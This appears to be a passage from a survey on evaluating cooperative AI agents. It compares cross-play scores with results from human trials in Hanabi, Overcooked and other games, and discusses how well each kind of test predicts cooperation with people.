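Some recent papers report scores separately for different kinds of partner. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* gives self-play and intra-algorithm cross-play scores separately from its "held-out" scores with agents from other zero-shot coordination methods. In one of its games, four agents have to reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990.0 with their training partners and 77.4 with agents from other training runs. The paper's method scored 982.0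 and 957.2 in the same two tests.

A gap that small could mean that the agents adapt to whichever goals their partners choose, or that every run learned to divide the goals the same way. Held-out partners that divide the goals differently can help distinguish these explanations. The main table contains only self-play, cross-play and the gap, and the held-out results are in an appendix.

Results for each seat also deserve separate reporting. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent whose decision rules were written by a language model. It compares the agent in Overcooked with two other agents based on language models and six trained baselines: self-play, population-based training (PBT), fictitious co-play (FCP), MEP, COLE and an agent that imitates human play. The new agent had the highest average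 in both seats in four of the five layouts, but in neither seat in the fifth, Forced Coordination.

In that layout, the seat completely changed the order of the baselines. FCP averaged 56.3 points in the first seat and 18.8 in the second, while PBT averaged 21.3 and 61.3. Averaging over both seats hides this difference, because the two methods then look almost equal, at about 38 and 41. The standard deviations are between 22 and 42 points, so some of the difference between seats may be chance.

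Yang and colleagues used a third kind of panel for Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games that comes with its own test partners. Their agent played 100 games with each of three official bots: a cooperator, a defector and one with mixed behaviour. Using official partners gives a method's designers less freedom to choose a panel that suits it. But three bots cover very few styles, and playing an equal number of games with each gives the defector a third of the weight, even if defectors are rare among the partners the agent will eventually meet.

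## Whether either score predicts cooperation with people

When an agent is meant to cooperate with people, both kinds of cross-play test it with AI partners as substitutes. Trials with people can therefore be used to check both tests. If a test is a good way to choose agents for people, it should rank them in roughly the same order as those trials do. Researchers have seldom made this comparison.

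### The Other-Play trial

Hu and colleagues recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and with no information about either. The researchers had chosen both agents for their cross-play scores. Some deals are much harder than others, so they used each deck twice, once with each agent and with a different person each time.

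| | Other-Play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score with people | 15.75 ± 1.23 | 9.15 ± 1.18 |
| Games in which the team lost all its lives | 45% | 85% |

The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on 2 and scored lower on 3. If the two agents were equally likely to win each untied deck, the chance of at least 15 wins in 18 would be (816 + 153 + 18 + 1)/2¹⁸, or 0.004. The difference between these two agents is therefore unlikely to be luck. But the trial used only one agent per method, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs.

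These scores count the cards placed before a team lost its last life, but the published rules give such a team zero. Only 3 of the 20 games with the self-play agent ended with a life left, so its average under those rules could not have exceeded 3 × 25/20 = 3.75. The limit for the Other-Play agent would have been 13.75.

The trial is weak evidence that cross-play predicts success with people. It compared only two agents, so a test with no predictive value would rank them correctly half the time. It was also hard to tell from the cross-play scores how badly the self-play agent would do with people. It averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in seed, about one point less than the 22.07 that SAD+AUX+OP averaged across network designs, but it was 6.6 points behind SAD+AUX+OP when they played with people.

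An untrained agent can also do well with people. Hu and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a hand-written Hanabi program, designed to play with people, averaged about 15 points.

### Scores and preferences

People may dislike a partner even if the team scores well. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's study *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had people play with an Other-Play agent and a rule-based program without telling them which was which. The game scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based program. The laboratory later described the Other-Play agent as one of the best at Hanabi, but said people strongly disliked playing with it and found it confusing and unpredictable.

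Lucas and Allen cite this study as evidence against intra-algorithm cross-play, on which Other-Play does well. The game scores partly support them, because Other-Play had no clear advantage over hand-written rules despite its high cross-play score. But the scores don't show that the Other-Play agent cooperated badly. Intra-algorithm cross-play is also of little use for comparing the two, because a program with fixed rules gets the same score in cross-play as in self-play.

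Both kinds of cross-play record only the team's score, so neither can show when people dislike a high-scoring partner. A tester who cares about trust or frustration has to ask people about them.

### Partners trained to imitate people

Researchers who can't arrange a human trial often use agents trained on records of human games instead. The Off-Belief Learning paper used one such agent, Clone Bot. Fourth-level Off-Belief Learning agents averaged about 16.8 points when paired with it, while Other-Play agents averaged 8.55.

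Of these two methods, Off-Belief Learning did better with agents that imitate people. It also scored higher in intra-algorithm cross-play, but lower with Lucas and Allen's panel of learned agents. For this pair, intra-algorithm cross-play was therefore the better predictor of performance with imitated people, even though the panel's partners were more varied.

A likely reason is that most of the panel's agents had developed arbitrary conventions in self-play. Human players also use conventions, but many of these build on the literal meaning of hints, which is also where Off-Belief Learning starts. An agent can therefore fail with self-play agents and still play fairly well with people. A panel of learned agents measures how well an agent copes with the habits those agents learned in training, which people may not share.

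Off-Belief Learning's intra-algorithm score was still too optimistic. Its agents scored about seven points less with Clone Bot than with one another.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, turned imitated people into a shared test for Hanabi. They built the partners as follows:

1. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi.
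2. They trained a neural network to predict each player's next move from what that player had seen. This method is called behavioural cloning.
3. They trained the resulting policy further in self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy.
4. They produced four partners this way, two for each number of players.

The third step is necessary because a cloned player copes poorly with positions that are missing from the records. Ordinary self-play would fix this but could also replace human conventions with private ones. The training therefore minimises a weighted sum:

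(1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × D

The self-play loss is lower when the agent plays better, and λ sets the weight of the penalty D. If p(a) is the cloned policy's probability for action a and q(a) is the new policy's, D is the sum of p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)) over all actions. Suppose the cloned policy hints blue 80% of the time in some position and discards the other 20%. A new policy that does each half the time has a penalty of 0.19, while one that hints blue 10% of the time and discards the other 90% has a penalty of 1.36. The penalty is largest when the agent stops making a move that people often make.

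To take the test, developers register their experiment in advance, and their agent then plays 1,000 games with the partners through an online interface. Dizdarević and colleagues keep the partners private so that nobody can tailor an agent to them, but have released 3,079 of the games played by people for training. An optional second test measures how well an agent predicts people's moves in games it has not seen.

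They also tested several existing approaches, including Off-Belief Learning, FCP, a best response to a cloned player and an agent based on the language model DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that current methods still have great difficulty producing agents that cooperate well with people in games with hidden information.

### The limits of imitated people

Agents that imitate people represent only the players whose games were recorded. All the games in the challenge follow the H-group conventions, a set of strategies that players learn on hanab.live. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that this leaves plenty of variety because players combine the strategies in different ways, but only two agents represent that variety for each number of players.

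The players in the released data are also very good: their two-player games average 23.37 points, and none scores below 13. The people from the board game club lost all their lives in 45% of their games, even with the better agent. A high score in the challenge is therefore better evidence of cooperation with practised players who share conventions than of cooperation with beginners.

The partners respond to what happens within a game, but their policies stay fixed from one game to the next. A person can learn over several games that a partner's blue hints have a special meaning. Tests with fixed partners therefore leave out the way people adapt to a partner across games.

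Dizdarević and colleagues tested how well the partners cooperated with the cloned policies, how well they predicted human moves, and how closely their style of play matched the records. All three checks measure resemblance to people. Researchers would have to test the same agents with the partners and with people to find out whether the agents rank in the same order.

Simmons and colleagues built their constrained partners without records of human play. To check how closely these partners resemble people, they had 20 people play the spacecraft game alone and compared their play, on 22 features, with that of agents with and without the constraints on reaction time and perception. They measured the distance between groups with a statistic that is zero for identical distributions. The constrained agents were closer to people (4.12) than the unconstrained agents were (7.41), but still clearly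 different from them, since two random halves of the human group were only 1.19 apart on average.

The constrained agents also resembled people more closely on some measures than on others. People held the side thrusters on for 299 milliseconds at a time, compared with 280 for constrained agents and 47 for unconstrained ones. But people took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, while constrained agents took 131, slightly less than unconstrained agents. Solo play doesn't show how people respond to a teammate, either.

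### Comparing the rankings

The most useful evidence comes from studies that test the same methods with both AI partners and people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports an Overcooked trial with 40 people. Each participant played 35 one-minute episodes, one for each combination of seven methods and five kitchen layouts, without knowing which method had produced their partner.

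The paper's own method trains an agent with partners that learn to avoid certain situations in the game. The comparison also includes E3T, which trains an agent with a copy of itself that sometimes moves at random, and GAMMA, which uses a generative model to create training partners. The table compares average cross-play scores, calculated from the published results for each layout, with the number of dishes teams delivered when one player was a person. Delivery counts are available for six methods.

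| Method | Intra-algorithm, all five layouts | Intra-algorithm, without Asymmetric Advantages | Deliveries per episode with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Blocking | 278.6 | 225.0 | 2.9 |
| FCP | 223.8 | 160.0 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 153.8 | 67.5 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153.4 | 131.8 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126.4 | 101.5 | 2.6 |
| MEP | 107.6 | 118.5 | 2.1 |

State Blocking ranks first in every column, but the order of the other methods changes a lot. The rank correlation between the first and last columns is only 0.03, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Much of this mismatch comes from the Asymmetric Advantages layout, where self-play agents from different runs cooperate almost perfectly. Leaving that layout out of the cross-play average raises the correlation to about 0.46, although the delivery counts still include it. With six methods, neither correlation is precise.

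Whichever average is used, FCP falls from second in cross-play to a tie for fourth with people, while E3T rises from fifth to second. E3T's random moves may prepare agents for human mistakes, but the trial did not test this.

The gap between self-play and cross-play scores would also have been misleading. FCP's gap is between 3 and 19 points in all five layouts. E3T's is at least 69 points in four of them, but its agents delivered nearly twice as many dishes with people as FCP's did.

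The trial can't show which kind of cross-play better predicts cooperation with people, because State Blocking also had the highest average with partners from other methods. But it suggests that cross-play can help with design decisions. The researchers chose State Blocking's settings by comparing intra-algorithm scores, and the resulting agents did best with people in all five layouts. They also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for coordination.

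Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, also used both kinds of partner. Their agent, TALENTS, groups training partners by style and estimates during a game which group its current partner most resembles. They compared it with GAMMA and with an ordinary best response to the training population. The panel had twelve unfamiliar partners with varied preferences, similar to those Wang and colleagues generated. These are the panel scores for agents trained with partners of that kind, in the three Overcooked layouts that also appeared in the human trial:

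| Agent | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALENTS | 842 | 643 | 57 |
| GAMMA | 574 | 513 | 48 |
| Best response | 470 | 454 | 79 |

In the trial, 119 people each played a four-minute round with every agent in one of the layouts. TALENTS had significantly higher team scores than both other agents, which matches its overall lead on the panel. Participants also rated it higher than the best-response agent for fluency and trust.

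Li and colleagues combined the human scores across layouts, so their results don't show whether the best-response agent also scored highest with people in Forced Coordination. They excluded inactive participants, and their test statistics imply that about 86 people remained in the score analysis. They also slowed the agents to human speed for the trial, so people did not play with exactly the same agents as the panel.

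People sometimes change strategy during a game, but fixed partners don't. Another experiment replaced the partner halfway through a game with one that had different preferences. TALENTS adjusted, but a version whose estimate of its partner could not easily change lost reward in the second half. A tester could include such switches in an AI panel to identify agents that fail when a person changes strategy.

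### A study designed to check the rankings

Simmons and colleagues describe cross-play as the field's standard substitute for human trials and note that researchers rarely test how well its rankings predict results with people. In their October 2026 paper, they plan to test this with 100 participants. Each person will land the spacecraft 20 times alone, 20 times with each of four types of agent, and 20 more times alone. The agents are trained by the constrained method, PBT, FCP or joint training.

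There will be ten separately trained agents of each type, and each will play with ten people. This lets the researchers separate the effect of a method from the luck of one training run, which the Other-Play trial could not do. They model person i's average score with agent type j as:

Score = β₀ + βⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼₖ + ε

Here β₀ is the expected score with the constrained method, and βⱼ is the difference for another type of agent. The person's skill is uᵢ, vⱼₖ is how far trained agent k deviates from others of its type, and ε is the remaining variation.

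Cross-play makes only one clear prediction for this study, that joint training will do worse with people than the other three methods. Averaged over all four families of AI partners, PBT, the constrained method and FCP scored nearly the same, and joint training scored about 17 points below the lowest of them. If the other three rank differently with people, that would hardly count against cross-play, because their cross-play scores were so close.

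The prediction also depends on the panel. With partners that neither had trained with, the constrained method and FCP were too close to distinguish. With only constrained partners, the constrained method led FCP by 20.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 43.7). The second comparison may predict human games better because constrained partners play more like people, but the constrained agents had trained with partners from that family. The human trial could help show which comparison is more useful.

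Even complete agreement with the human ranking would leave some doubt, because four methods can be ranked in 24 ways and a random ranking would match the human one 1 time in 24.

### The claim for inter-algorithm cross-play

According to an MIT Lincoln Laboratory article, the Any-Play researchers consider inter-algorithm cross-play the best predictor of how a cooperative AI would perform with people. However, they did not test Any-Play with people, and the article acknowledges that it is still a hypothesis that these scores are good indicators of human preference. Allen makes a narrower claim, calling the test the most realistic way to evaluate cooperative AI with other AI when testing with people is impossible.

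The argument that inter-algorithm cross-play predicts cooperation with people is that people, like agents from other algorithms, don't share the tested agent's training. But Off-Belief Learning's results with the panel and with Clone Bot suggest that a partner from another algorithm can be just as unlike a person.

Allen also points to a DeepMind agent that trained with diverse partners and then succeeded with people in Overcooked. That result supports diverse training, but it doesn't test whether inter-algorithm scores predict results with people. DeepMind's method was probably FCP, which had only middling results with people in the State Blocking trial.

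Wang and colleagues' Overcooked experiments better support a weaker claim, that scores with unfamiliar AI partners can predict the human ranking, but only if those partners differ in ways that matter to people playing the game. In the Counter Circuit layout, the panel with generated preferences matched the human ranking and the panel of self-play agents did not, although both panels consisted of partners from outside the agent's own training.
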